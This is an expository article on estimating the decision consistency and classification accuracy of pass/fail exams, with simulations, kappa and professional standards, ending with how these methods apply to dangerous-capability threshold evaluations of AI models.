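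The D method only works as well as the distribution it uses. If a testing programme assumes a standard normal distribution but its candidates are mostly near the cut, the estimated accuracy will be too high. Lee suggests that the D method may suit group figures and the P method may suit a focus on individuals, such as in adaptive testing.

Averaging over people can also give the right answer if we multiply each person's likelihood by the distribution of ability in the group before rescaling it. In the simplified example with a standard error of 0.40, someone with an estimate of 0.30 then has a curve centred on 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Their chance of truly belonging above the cut is 0.757, compared with 0.773 if we ignore the group. Averaging these adjusted chances over everyone gives 0.879, the same as integrating over the population. Guo mentions this option but leaves out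 the group distribution, which treats every ability in his range as equally likely beforehand.

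## How close do the estimates come to the truth?

The methods often give different figures for the same exam, and researchers usually need a simulation to tell which figure is closest to the truth.

### A simulation with a known answer

Wan and colleagues simulated a pool of 10,000 right/wrong questions and 1,000 written questions marked from 0 to 4, with properties similar to those of the bar exams. They also simulated 1,000 candidates, each with one ability for the right/wrong questions and another for the written ones. To find the true consistency, they drew two random tests from the pool, counted how many candidates got the same result on both, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. They then drew 100 single tests and applied each method to each test.

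The simulation covered eight test lengths and three correlations between the two abilities (0.5, 0.8 and 1). The cut scores were 50%, 65% and 80% of the maximum, applied first one at a time and then all together. Wan and colleagues tested the normal-curve shortcut, Livingston and Lewis's method, the compound multinomial, and Brennan and Wan's bootstrap, which creates imaginary retests by drawing at random from each candidate's own answers. They left out Breyer and Lewis's method because a sensible way of splitting a test depends on its content, and simulated questions have no content.

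The table shows the results for the shortest test, with 25 right/wrong questions and 2 written ones, when the two abilities correlate at 0.5. It omits the bootstrap, which gave almost the same figures as the compound multinomial.

| | Consistency, cut at 65% | Kappa, cut at 65% | Consistency, cut at 80% | Kappa, cut at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.696 | 0.397 | 0.873 | 0.282 |
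| Normal-curve shortcut | 0.707 | 0.379 | 0.893 | 0.281 |
| Livingston and Lewis | 0.706 | 0.382 | 0.883 | 0.176 |
| Compound multinomial | 0.768 | 0.521 | 0.871 | 0.459 |
| Compound multinomial, corrected | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.874 | 0.263 |

At the 65% cut, which is close to the mean score, the uncorrected compound multinomial estimated consistency at 77% when it was really 70%, because it relies on raw proportions, which are too spread out. The correction removed almost all of this error. The normal-curve shortcut and Livingston and Lewis's method were about one percentage point too high at this cut. In most of the other conditions, they were within two points of the true consistency. On the longest test, with 200 right/wrong questions and 10 written ones, even the uncorrected compound multinomial was within one point at the 65% cut.

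Kappa is harder to estimate. At the 80% cut, the true value is 0.282, but the uncorrected compound multinomial gives 0.459 and Livingston and Lewis's method gives 0.176. Wan and colleagues couldn't explain why Livingston and Lewis's method did so badly at this cut and left the question for later research.

They say that this problem almost disappears when both kinds of question measure the same ability, but that claim seems to be based on a copying error. In their table of errors in kappa, the Livingston and Lewis column for this case is identical to the corresponding column in their table of errors in consistency. Their own estimates and true values imply that kappa is too low by 0.094 on the shortest test, but the table gives an error of +0.015. If the abilities are the same, the problem does shrink on tests with 200 right/wrong questions. If the abilities have a correlation of 0.5, kappa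 is still too low by 0.064 on the longest test.

The simulation also favored the normal-curve shortcut and Livingston and Lewis's method. Its questions resemble those on the bar exams, so its scores are close to a bell shape, which suits the shortcut and is easy to fit with Livingston and Lewis's beta curve. Wan and colleagues warn that both methods might do worse on very lopsided scores.

### A curve that ends below the cutoff

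An earlier comparison may explain why Livingston and Lewis's method has trouble estimating kappa at high cutoffs. Lee and colleagues fitted the two-parameter and four-parameter beta binomial models and a three-parameter item response model to ACT's Work Keys job-skills tests. They used four forms of Locating Information (32 questions, four cutoffs) and three forms of Applied Mathematics (30 questions, five cutoffs). About 3,000 people took each form, except for one mathematics form that 19,158 people took.

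With all the cutoffs applied together, the models' consistency estimates for Locating Information differed by at most 0.09. On Form C, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.60, while kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. At a single high cutoff, kappa could differ far more between models. On Form B, about 6% of people reached Level 4, which took 25 right answers and had a true cutoff of 0.78.

| Model | Consistency | Kappa | Accuracy | False passes | False failures |
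| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item response model | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Four-parameter beta | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Two-parameter beta | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The fitted four-parameter curve ended below 0.78, so the model counted everyone who reached Level 4 as a false pass. Accuracy was therefore the share of people who didn't reach Level 4, which is 94%. That is slightly higher than the two-parameter model's figure, so the accuracy alone would give no reason to suspect a problem.

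The four-parameter curves were severely skewed, with many people bunched just below the upper limit. Those people all have a similar chance of passing, so passing once does little to predict who would pass again, and kappa falls almost to zero. The same thing happened at the top two cutoffs on Forms A, B and C, and at the top cutoff on Form D.

Checking the models' fit to the observed scores would not have helped. The four-parameter model predicted that 5.8% of people would reach Level 4 on Form B, close to the actual 6.0%, while the two-parameter model predicted about 9.5%. All three models produced bell-shaped distributions of observed scores, but the four-parameter model's true-score curve looked very different from the other two. Lee and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't make the four-parameter curve wrong, since nobody knows the real shape. The item response model's more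 familiar shape came partly from the software, which starts from a normal distribution by default.

Livingston and Lewis's method uses the same kind of four-parameter curve. If that curve sometimes ended near or below the 80% cut in Wan and colleagues' simulation, kappa would have been too low on average and would have varied a lot from one simulated test to the next. It did vary a lot on the shortest test, where its standard deviation was 0.057, compared with 0.036 for the compound multinomial. Wan and colleagues didn't report the curve's fitted limits, so this is only a plausible explanation.

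### Higher figures are not better figures

On real exams, the methods' estimates keep falling in the same order. Gundula (2012), in *Comparing the Correctness of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, applied three methods to the reading and mathematics tests that about 128,000 sixth-graders took in Ontario, and to entrance exams that 6,191 people took for the University of Malawi. Lee's item response method tended to give the highest estimates of consistency and accuracy, followed by the compound multinomial and then Livingston and Lewis's method. Gundula also describes an earlier study by Knupp, which compared methods on a test that 3,000 eighth-graders took. The item response model again gave higher estimates than the compound multinomial, and the normal-curve shortcut gave the lowest.

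Gundula recommends the compound multinomial for exams that use total scores and Lee's method for exams that use item response theory. He argues partly that the compound multinomial reflects how markers score written questions, which the effective test length in Livingston and Lewis's method does not. But when Wan and colleagues simulated exams with written questions, Livingston and Lewis's method was closer to the true consistency than the uncorrected compound multinomial if the cut was near the mean. Lee's method gives higher figures partly because it assumes more closely matched forms, and Lee and colleagues warn against choosing a model because its indices are higher.

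Some of the differences in Gundula's study are surprisingly large. These are his figures for the Ontario reading test at the cut that decides whether a pupil has met the provincial standard:

| Method | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Livingston and Lewis | 0.909 | 0.928 |
| Compound multinomial | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Lee's item response method | 0.970 | 0.972 |

(His main table gives the compound multinomial a consistency of 0.980, but his other tables imply 0.970, so this is probably a misprint.)

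Livingston and Lewis's method implies that 9% of pupils would get a different result on a second form, and the other two methods imply 3%. All three figures look too low. Gundula gives the test a reliability of 0.87 and describes this cut as the closest of the four to the mean. With a cut exactly at the mean, the normal-curve shortcut gives a consistency of only 0.84, which means 16% of pupils would get a different result. For the shortcut to give 0.97, as the other two methods do, about 97% of pupils would have to be on the same side of the cut. One possible cause is how the cuts were converted, because Ontario sets them on the ability scale while all three methods need them as total scores. Whatever the cause, it seems unwise to use these figures as evidence for any of the methods.

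Gundula also concludes that all three methods are unbiased, but his test can't show that. He drew 100 random samples of each of several sizes, from 1,500 to 6,000 pupils for the Ontario tests, and compared the average estimate with the figure that the same method gave for the whole population. For reading, 137 of the 144 differences were within one percentage point, and the largest was 1.9 points. This shows that samples of 1,500 give nearly the same answer, on average, as the full population, but a method that was always ten points too high would produce equally small differences.

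### Comparing the item response methods

Yakut and Önen report that in a 2012 study by Wyse and Hao, Guo's method generally gave the highest estimates of accuracy and consistency, followed by Rudner's and then Lee's. This order doesn't show which method is closest to the truth.

Yakut and Önen compared the three methods by simulating the answers of 500 or 1,000 people to tests of 15 or 30 questions. They used the one-, two- and three-parameter models to generate the answers, and set cuts at abilities of −0.75, 0 and 0.75. They knew each person's true ability, so they could count how often the test put people on the correct side of the cut. They also analysed each set of answers with the two models that had not generated it.

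Rudner's method had the smallest errors. Lee's had larger errors for kappa, and Guo's had larger errors for false passes and false failures. Guo's larger errors make some sense, because the method assumes every ability is equally likely before taking a person's answers into account. This assumption matters more on a short test, where the answers provide less information about the person's ability.

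Rudner's method may not have the same advantage on other tests. Lee's method is the right choice for an exam that passes people on their total score, even though Rudner's has smaller errors. Small differences between methods can also be due to chance. If 85% of 500 simulated people are classified correctly, that percentage has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

Lathrop and Cheng's 2013 simulation compared Rudner's and Lee's methods for estimating classification accuracy, but not consistency, with different sample sizes, test lengths and cut scores. Yakut and Önen list it among the studies in which fitting the wrong item response model affected the indices. Nobody knows which model generated the answers on a real exam, so it is worth calculating the indices under more than one.

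### What throws the estimates off

**Linked questions.** All of these methods assume that, among people of equal ability, luck on one question has no bearing on luck on another. On the Ontario reading test, however, all 36 questions are about five passages, so a pupil who happens to know a lot about the subject of one passage has an advantage on every question about it. Most simulations can't show how much such links harm the estimates, because the researcher programs the simulated candidates to fit the assumption.

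This shared luck can make a test look more reliable than it is. Suppose a 40-question test has five passages with eight questions each. Reading ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, luck with the passages for 7% and luck with individual questions for 13%. The reliability for a second form with new passages is therefore 0.80. Coefficient alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, would be about 0.86, because it counts most of the passage luck as ability. With a cut at the mean, the normal-curve shortcut would then give a consistency of 0.83 instead of 0.80.

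The normal-curve shortcut and Livingston and Lewis's method both depend on the reliability that the user supplies, so a poor reliability estimate can throw them off. Wan and colleagues show this with the real bar exams. They converted the total scores and the cut score to a bell-shaped scale, which changes almost nobody's result, so consistency should stay the same. The compound multinomial and bootstrap estimates nearly did. The other two methods gave somewhat different figures because the estimated reliability fell from 0.866 to 0.850 in one jurisdiction and from 0.853 to 0.834 in the other. With a cut at the mean, the drop from 0.866 to 0.850 would lower the shortcut's estimate by one percentage point.

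In Wan and colleagues' simulation of an exam with two kinds of question, the errors in estimated consistency were about as small when the two kinds tested abilities with a correlation of 0.5 as when they tested the same ability. The main exception was kappa from Livingston and Lewis's method at high cut scores. The reliability coefficient used in the simulation treated the two kinds of question as separate parts of the exam, which probably helped keep the errors small.

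**Short tests.** The uncorrected compound multinomial overestimated consistency by 0.072 on the shortest test at the 65% cut and by only 0.008 on the longest. The bootstrap also fails completely if a section has only one question, because every simulated retest of that section then repeats the same answer.

The studies described here provide little evidence about small groups. Gundula always used at least 1,500 people, and Yakut and Önen always used at least 500. Small samples probably affect item response models the most, because a three-parameter model of a 30-question test has to estimate 90 properties of the questions before it can be used to estimate the accuracy or consistency of decisions.

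### How much would the figure change with a new sample?

An estimate of accuracy or consistency depends on which people took the test and which questions were on it. Wan and colleagues measured the effect of the questions by drawing new ones for each of their 100 simulated tests. The table shows the standard deviation of Livingston and Lewis's consistency estimate when the two abilities correlated at 0.5.

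| Cut score | 25 right/wrong and 2 written questions | 200 right/wrong and 10 written questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the maximum | 0.047 | 0.009 |
| 65% | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.049 | 0.011 |

On the short test, a different set of questions could easily move the estimate by five percentage points. Some of that is a real difference between tests, because a fixed cut of 50% is easier to reach on some sets of questions than on others. Gundula measured how much the estimate varies with the choice of people. For the reading test, he found standard deviations of 0.011 or less in samples of 1,500. His figures are only a rough guide, because they don't consistently shrink as the samples get larger, as they should. Still, the comparison suggests that on a short test the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of people, and testing more people doesn't reduce the variation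 due to the questions.

Published indices don't always come with a standard error. Lee and colleagues report their Work Keys figures to two decimal places without one, even though Huynh had published formulas for pass/fail tests about twenty years earlier. Testers who use a model without such a formula can resample their examinees with replacement, refit the model each time and see how much the index varies. This variation reflects only which people were sampled and assumes the model is correct, so it would not show that another model gives a kappa of 0.43 instead of 0.08.

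### What a real retest would add

Wan and colleagues simulated candidates' answers with item response models, while the methods they tested rely on normal curves, beta curves or raw proportions. This made the test fairer than one in which the simulated candidates follow exactly the model that the method assumes. But simulated candidates don't get tired, remember questions or learn between sittings. A simulation can show that a method correctly predicts the agreement between two forms for people who never change, but a retest is needed to measure how much real people change.

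Huynh's estimates of kappa came out a little too high in Schaefer's retest, but the retest can't show whether the model was slightly wrong or the students had changed. To find out, a testing programme could give some people two forms on the same day and others the same two forms a week apart. If the estimate matched the first group but not the second, the difference would come from changes in the people. Gundula also recommends repeating his comparison with two sittings.

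Such a study needs many people. If 80% of 325 people, the number in Schaefer's study, get the same result twice, the standard error of that percentage is 2.2 points. That is larger than most of the errors Wan and colleagues found for the normal-curve shortcut and Livingston and Lewis's method. Reducing it to one point would take 1,600 people. Even then, the retest would check only the consistency estimate, not the accuracy estimate.

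## How high is high enough, and what can a single figure hide?

If half the candidates pass an exam, a consistency of 0.90 requires a reliability of about 0.95. If 95% pass, assigning passes at random at that rate would also reach about 0.90. A published consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate.

### Reliability when half the candidates pass

Suppose scores on two forms follow bell curves and the cut is at the median. If *r* is the reliability, the normal-curve shortcut gives

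consistency = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For accuracy, we compare the observed score with the true score instead of a second observed score. Their correlation is √*r*, so

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√*r*)/π

The arcsine comes from geometry. We can plot each person's two scores and rescale the graph so that people are scattered equally in every direction from the centre. The two cuts are then straight lines through the centre, and the cosine of the angle between them is *r*. People in the two wedges between the lines get different decisions on the two forms. With a reliability of 0.80, the angle is 36.9 degrees, so the wedges take up 73.7 of the 360 degrees and contain 20.5% of the people.

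| Reliability | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 | 0.747 | 0.816 |
| 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.852 |
| 0.90 | 0.856 | 0.898 |
| 0.95 | 0.899 | 0.928 |

Even with a reliability of 0.90, which most testers would consider high, about one person in seven would get a different pass/fail result on a second form of the test. Halving that share would require a reliability of about 0.975 and a test more than four times as long.

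Wolkowitz and Smith (2024), in *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates*, simulated 1,000 people with nearly normal scores and a reliability of 0.898. For a cut score at the median, the formula gives a consistency of 0.855. Livingston and Lewis's method and the normal-curve shortcut both gave 0.857 there, which was the lowest value either produced at any cut score.

### Moving the cut

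In the next table, reliability stays at 0.80 and only the pass rate changes. Scores are still normally distributed, and the true cutoff matches the cut score.

| Pass rate | Agreement by chance | Consistency | Kappa | Accuracy | Share of failures that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.795 | 0.590 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 70% | 0.580 | 0.822 | 0.577 | 0.873 | 0.247 |
| 90% | 0.820 | 0.912 | 0.514 | 0.939 | 0.425 |
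| 95% | 0.905 | 0.950 | 0.469 | 0.966 | 0.515 |

Consistency and accuracy both rise as the exam gets easier to pass, even though it is no more precise. At a 95% pass rate, the exam classifies almost 97% of people correctly, yet more than half of the people it fails should have passed. This happens because very few people are truly below the standard, while many more are a little above it and can fail through bad luck.

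Consistency depends on the cut score in real exams too. Wolkowitz and Smith calculated it at every possible cut score for an 80-question licensing exam that 1,509 people took. Livingston and Lewis's method gave a consistency of 0.761 at a cut of 61, 0.857 at 66 and 0.946 at 69.

The figure also depends on the method used to estimate it. With a cut of 65 on the same exam, Livingston and Lewis's method gave 0.827, the normal-curve shortcut gave 0.872, and a newer method of Wolkowitz's gave 0.856. For each score, Wolkowitz's method takes everyone who scored within about two standard errors of it and counts how many are on the same side of the cut.

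### The dispute over kappa

Psychometricians disagree about whether to correct consistency for chance. Nelson (2007), in *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores*, quotes the psychometrician Berk, who argued in 2000 that plain agreement is unbiased and easy to calculate and explain. He considered kappa, which corrects for chance, biased and hard to interpret because of its many limitations. His argument about bias seems the weaker one, because kappa's sampling bias shrinks as the sample grows, and plain agreement also depends on the accuracy of the model when testers estimate it from one sitting.

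Wolkowitz and Smith object that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. In their example, 100 people take an exam twice. Ninety pass both times, five fail both times, three fail and then pass, and two pass and then fail. Agreement is 95%, but kappa is only 0.64. They cite this as one reason licensing exams rarely use kappa.

However, the lower figure reflects a real weakness of the exam in the example. Three of the eight people who failed the first time passed the second time. Anyone who failed would care much more about that 3 in 8 than about the 95%.

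Research on agreement between raters also gives chance correction some support. Grant, Button and Snook (2016), in *An Evaluation of Interrater Reliability Measures on Binary Tasks Using d-Prime*, simulated raters with a known ability to tell two categories apart and compared five measures of agreement. The phi coefficient performed best as one category became rarer, followed by kappa. Phi and kappa are equal for two parallel forms of a pass/fail test because both forms have the same pass rate.

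With parallel forms, kappa also has a simple interpretation:

chance that someone who passed would pass again = pass rate + kappa × failure rate

In an extreme case from Nelson, a Latin American engineering school gave 11,190 applicants a 25-question physics test, and 3% passed. Consistency was 0.96 by all three methods used, but a test that failed everyone would have had a consistency of 1. The kappas ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. By the formula, only about a fifth to a third of those who passed would pass again.

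Kappa still isn't a pure measure of the test's quality. In the table above, it falls from 0.590 to 0.469 although the reliability never changes. The best practice is probably to report consistency together with the pass rate, because readers can then work out kappa for themselves:

kappa = 1 − (1 − *p*) / (2 × pass rate × failure rate)

### Errors as a share of whom?

People often confuse the three error rates from the ten-question example. The next table adds false failures and a second group. In the first group, half the people have a true score of 0.6 and half have 0.8. In the second, one person in ten has 0.6 and the rest have 0.8.

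| | False passes, first group | False failures, first group | False passes, second group | False failures, second group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of everyone | 0.191 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.109 |
| Share of people who should have got the other result | 0.382 | 0.121 | 0.382 | 0.121 |
| Share of people who got this result | 0.303 | 0.164 | 0.046 | 0.638 |

In the first group, 30% of passes are false, compared with fewer than 5% in the second. An unqualified person is equally likely to pass in both groups, but the second has fewer unqualified people. The share of failures that are false rises from 16% in the first group to 64% in the second.

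The percentage of all candidates who are misclassified is useful for estimating the total number of errors. A regulator who wants to know how well the exam stops unqualified people needs the percentage of them who pass.

The term "false positive rate" is also used in two ways. In medicine, it usually means the share of healthy people who test positive, which corresponds to the second row. Lee and colleagues use it for a share of everyone tested. The second row stays constant here only because everyone on the same side of the cutoff has the same true score. In a real group, it would rise if more of the unqualified people had true scores just below the cutoff.

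### People near the cut

With normally distributed scores, a reliability of 0.80 and the cutoff at the median, average accuracy is 0.852. The next table divides the same group by how far each person's true score is from the cutoff, in standard errors.

| Distance from the cutoff | Share of the group | Accuracy | Share of all wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 0.5 standard errors | 20% | 0.597 | 54% |
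| 0.5 to 1 | 19% | 0.770 | 29% |
| 1 to 2 | 30% | 0.921 | 16% |
| More than 2 | 32% | 0.995 | 1% |

The 20% of test takers closest to the cutoff account for more than half of the wrong decisions. Their consistency is 0.525, so a second sitting would match their first result only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The test is almost never wrong about the one-third of test takers farthest from the cutoff, and they raise the overall average.

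The average standard error can also understate the uncertainty near the cut. Nelson analysed a 70-question test with an average standard error of 3.32 questions. For someone with 49 right (70%), the standard error was 3.47 if testers matched the questions on successive forms and 3.86 if they drew them at random. If the cut were 35, those figures would be 3.79 and 4.21.

### What the professional standards require

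The main American guide is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The three organizations offer the 1999 and 2014 editions as free downloads in their *Open Access files*.

Under Standard 2.15 of the 1999 edition, anyone who uses a test to put people in categories should estimate the percentage who would be classified the same way twice, on the same form or on alternate forms. Under Standard 2.14, testers should also report the standard error near each cut score. Standard 14.15 requires estimates of the reliability of decisions based on credentialing tests.

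The 2014 edition keeps the main requirement as Standard 2.16, but it refers to two "replications of the procedure" instead of two forms. Testers therefore have to decide what would change between replications. Coefficient alpha from one sitting does not reflect differences between days, as Lee and Harris point out. If alpha is 0.90 but the reliability across days is 0.80, consistency for a cut score at the median is 0.795 rather than the 0.856 calculated from alpha.

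Standards 2.15 and 2.16 cover consistency but not accuracy, so a testing programme can meet them without estimating how many unqualified people pass. Consistency is easier to verify with a retest, which may be a good reason to require it first, but licensing boards usually worry most about passing unqualified people.

### Published figures

Nelson reports consistency for several real exams, each at a cut score of 70%. The licensing exams come from the south-eastern United States and the certification exam from Australasia. He estimated consistency with the normal-curve shortcut and the two beta-binomial models.

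| Exam | People | Questions | Pass rate | Normal-curve shortcut | Two-parameter beta | Four-parameter beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | 267 | 150 | 83% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Licensing | 649 | 60 | 64% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Licensing | 59 | 60 | 54% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Certification | 3,142 | 60 | 47% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Some of the first exam's lead comes from its higher pass rate, but its kappa, calculated from the shortcut's consistency and the observed pass rate, is still higher, at about 0.72 compared with 0.65 for the second exam. On the third exam, the choice of model changes the estimate by up to nine percentage points. Nelson found that the four-parameter model fitted better and gave higher consistency when a score distribution had a prominent cluster of people in its tail, as the third exam's did.

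Puhan, of the Educational Testing Service, examined 29 teacher certification tests with the RELCLASS program. Accuracy ranged from 0.827 to 0.999 and consistency from 0.760 to 0.999. Both rose as the cut score moved away from the mean score, and both were higher for multiple-choice tests than for tests with written answers. The figures of 0.999 need not indicate excellent tests, since a lottery that passed 99.95% of people would have the same consistency.

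School tests cover a similar range. Young and Yoon, for example, found consistency of 77% to 96%. Kentucky now publishes accuracy tables for each grade, subject and form of its state tests. *The Accuracy of Students’ Novice, Apprentice, Proficient, and Distinguished Classifications* (Mulolli, Fan and Dickinson, 2025) also compares overall accuracy with earlier years, going back to 2012. Readers can use the separate tables for each form to check whether pupils who got one form were more likely to be put in the wrong category.

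### Is there a minimum?

The 2014 *Standards* set no minimum and leave the acceptable level to professional judgement. They call for more precision when a decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse, and allow less when other evidence will support the decision or a mistake is easy to correct.

The National Commission for Certifying Agencies, an American accreditor, lets certification programmes report decision consistency instead of an ordinary reliability coefficient, according to the documentation for Lertap, a test-analysis program. Lertap calculates four statistics that could be reported as decision consistency, including plain agreement, kappa and Livingston's coefficient, which gives more weight to people whose scores are far from the cut. In the earlier example of an exam with normally distributed scores, a reliability of 0.80 and a 95% pass rate, plain agreement and Livingston's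 coefficient are both about 0.95, while kappa is 0.47. Programmes that report decision consistency therefore need to state which statistic they used.

The best-known rule of thumb comes from Subkoviak (1988), who wrote that a test for serious decisions should be long enough for a consistency above 0.85, and that a full-period classroom test should reach at least 0.75. If scores are normally distributed and the cut is at the median, these consistencies correspond to reliabilities of about 0.89 and 0.71.

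Wolkowitz and Smith broadly accept 0.85 as a goal for high-stakes exams, but they don't think it is always realistic for licensing and certification. They think each programme should decide as a matter of policy how much disagreement it can tolerate. They suggest that a lower figure may be justified if the exam has many questions aimed at barely qualified candidates, because scores would then cluster at the cut score.

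That justification seems doubtful, because questions aimed at the cut help separate the people near it, as the ten extra questions did in Rudner's example. A better justification for a low figure is that most candidates are close to the standard, perhaps because they studied until they were just about ready.

Subkoviak recognised that consistency should be higher when the groups who pass and fail are unequal in size, so 0.85 can't be the right minimum at every pass rate. Random pass/fail decisions would reach 0.85 if about 92% of people passed. One way to adjust the rule is to hold kappa constant. When half of people pass, a consistency of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. At a 95% pass rate, the same kappa would require a consistency of 0.97.

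An exam board could instead set limits on the errors it cares about. Suppose it wants no more than 5% of the people who pass to be unqualified, and its exam has normally distributed scores and a reliability of 0.80. At a 50% pass rate, about 15% of those who pass are unqualified, three times the limit. At a 95% pass rate, the figure is below 1%, well within the limit, but 52% of those who fail are qualified, which would matter to a board that also cared about fairness to candidates.

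## Can an index defined over many examinees describe one AI model?

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer may test whether it has a dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks that would otherwise need an expert. The developer sets a capability threshold and flags the model if its score is high enough. Unlike on an exam, a high score is undesirable, because the developer may then have to tighten its safeguards or delay the release.

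This reverses the sense of "pass" and "fail" without changing the arithmetic.

| Exam | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| True score | Expected success rate on the kind of task in question |
| Cut score | Lowest score at which the developer flags the model |
| False pass | Wrong flag: the score reaches the cut, but the true capability is below the threshold |
| False failure | Wrong clearance: the score is below the cut, but the true capability is at or above the threshold |

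Licensing boards usually worry most about false passes, which occur above the cut score, whereas a developer testing for dangerous capabilities should usually worry most about wrong clearances, which occur below it. Lowering the cut score makes wrong clearances rarer but wrong flags more common. A licensing board might reject that trade, but a developer could reasonably accept it if a wrong flag only leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

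The rest of the method is harder to apply to an AI model. An exam's accuracy figure depends on which tests count as equivalent, what the true score is an average of, and the group of candidates. With a single model, the evaluator has to choose the first two much more deliberately, and there is no group of candidates.

### The same tasks again, or new ones?

A consistency figure depends on what counts as a replication of the test. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, suggests defining a replication by which conditions, such as the questions, the day or the marker, stay fixed and which vary. If the tester means a condition to vary but the data contain only one instance of it, the estimated reliability will probably be too high and the estimated error too low.

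AI evaluators can easily make this mistake. People remember questions they have seen, but a developer can run a model on the same tasks a hundred times, starting afresh each time. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that this makes roughly independent repeats easier to arrange than with people, though it doesn't guarantee them. Rerunning a model is also much cheaper than writing new tasks.

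However, reruns leave out the luck of which tasks the evaluator happened to pick. Let *m* be the model's average chance of success across the whole domain of tasks, and *V* the variance of that chance from task to task. If the evaluation uses *n* typical tasks and runs each one once, the variance of the model's score is

same tasks again: [*m*(1 − *m*) − *V*] / *n*

new tasks each time: *m*(1 − *m*) / *n*

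Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each task in half of a domain and a 0.3 chance on each task in the other half, so that *m* is 0.6 and *V* is 0.09. On 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points if every run uses the same tasks and 4.9 if each run uses new tasks. If the model instead always solves 60% of the domain's tasks and never solves the rest, its score would not vary across reruns of the same tasks, but the standard error with new tasks would remain 4.9 points.

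Averaging many runs of each task reduces the standard error for new tasks only to a limit. In the 0.9 and 0.3 example, ten runs per task reduce it from 4.9 points to 3.2, but getting it below 3.0 requires more tasks.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) seems to contain an extreme real case. A system called GPT-6 Luna Decisions appears to have got the same 1,134 of 1,271 questions right in all three runs, a success rate of 89.2%. With a cut at 90%, it would fail every time, so its consistency over reruns would be 1. But if its success rate across all such questions is also 89.2%, it would pass on about a fifth of new sets of 1,271 questions, so its consistency over new sets would be only 0.69.

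Repeatable behaviour isn't always correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) repeatedly ran AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task, on the same tasks. Agents generally succeeded more often on tasks where their behaviour varied little between runs. But on the hard tasks, the scoring marked 52 of the 61 most consistent pairs of task and model as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in unexpected wording, so more than half of the 61 were still consistently wrong.

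*New Report* (2026), from the American standards institute NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a benchmark's own questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider set of similar questions. The error intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

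NIST gives an example in which a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions. One set had word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question. By the formulas above, reruns would therefore miss more of the error on the table questions.

For a capability threshold, new tasks are usually the right kind of replication. For example, a developer wants to know whether a model can find and exploit software flaws in general, and the flaws in the test are only a sample. The exception is an evaluation that includes every task the developer cares about.

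Evaluators who use item response theory may choose the narrower replication without noticing, because its models normally assume closely matched forms, as Lee's method does. One remedy Brennan describes is to treat the questions' properties as random draws. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication NIST was announcing, uses mixed models to do this for difficulty.

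### Classification accuracy for an AI judge

The same choice explains a puzzling result in Zhu (2026), *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Many AI evaluations use a language model as a judge to mark another model's answers. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 constructed answers to science questions, each against a checklist of ten claims. He knew which claims each answer contained, so he could compare the judge's pass/fail decisions with error-free ones. He did this for the 180 answers on which the judge returned usable marks. He also applied the two-parameter form of Livingston and Lewis's method to both sets of marks.

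| Claims needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Livingston and Lewis, judge's marks | Livingston and Lewis, error-free marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

Perfect marking gets an accuracy of at most 0.846 because the method treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set. An answer that contains five of these ten claims might contain only three of another ten. This uncertainty matters when asking whether the answer would pass under a different checklist, but not when asking whether the judge marked it correctly using this one.

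Zhu classified written answers, so his examinees were not AI models. There may be no published study that estimates classification accuracy or decision consistency for AI models judged against a capability threshold.

### What is a model's true capability?

A person brings their own methods to an exam, but evaluators choose how an AI model approaches one. They write its prompt, give it tools, and decide how much time and how many attempts it gets. They often try several setups to find one that brings out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers elicitation experiments together with evaluation protocol design.

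A true score for an AI model is therefore its expected success rate over a domain of tasks under a stated setup. Takayama and Shimizu similarly define ability as performance within a particular benchmark domain and evaluation protocol. They put results from two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, on one scale. One leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the other recorded only whether its answer was right. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two protocols.

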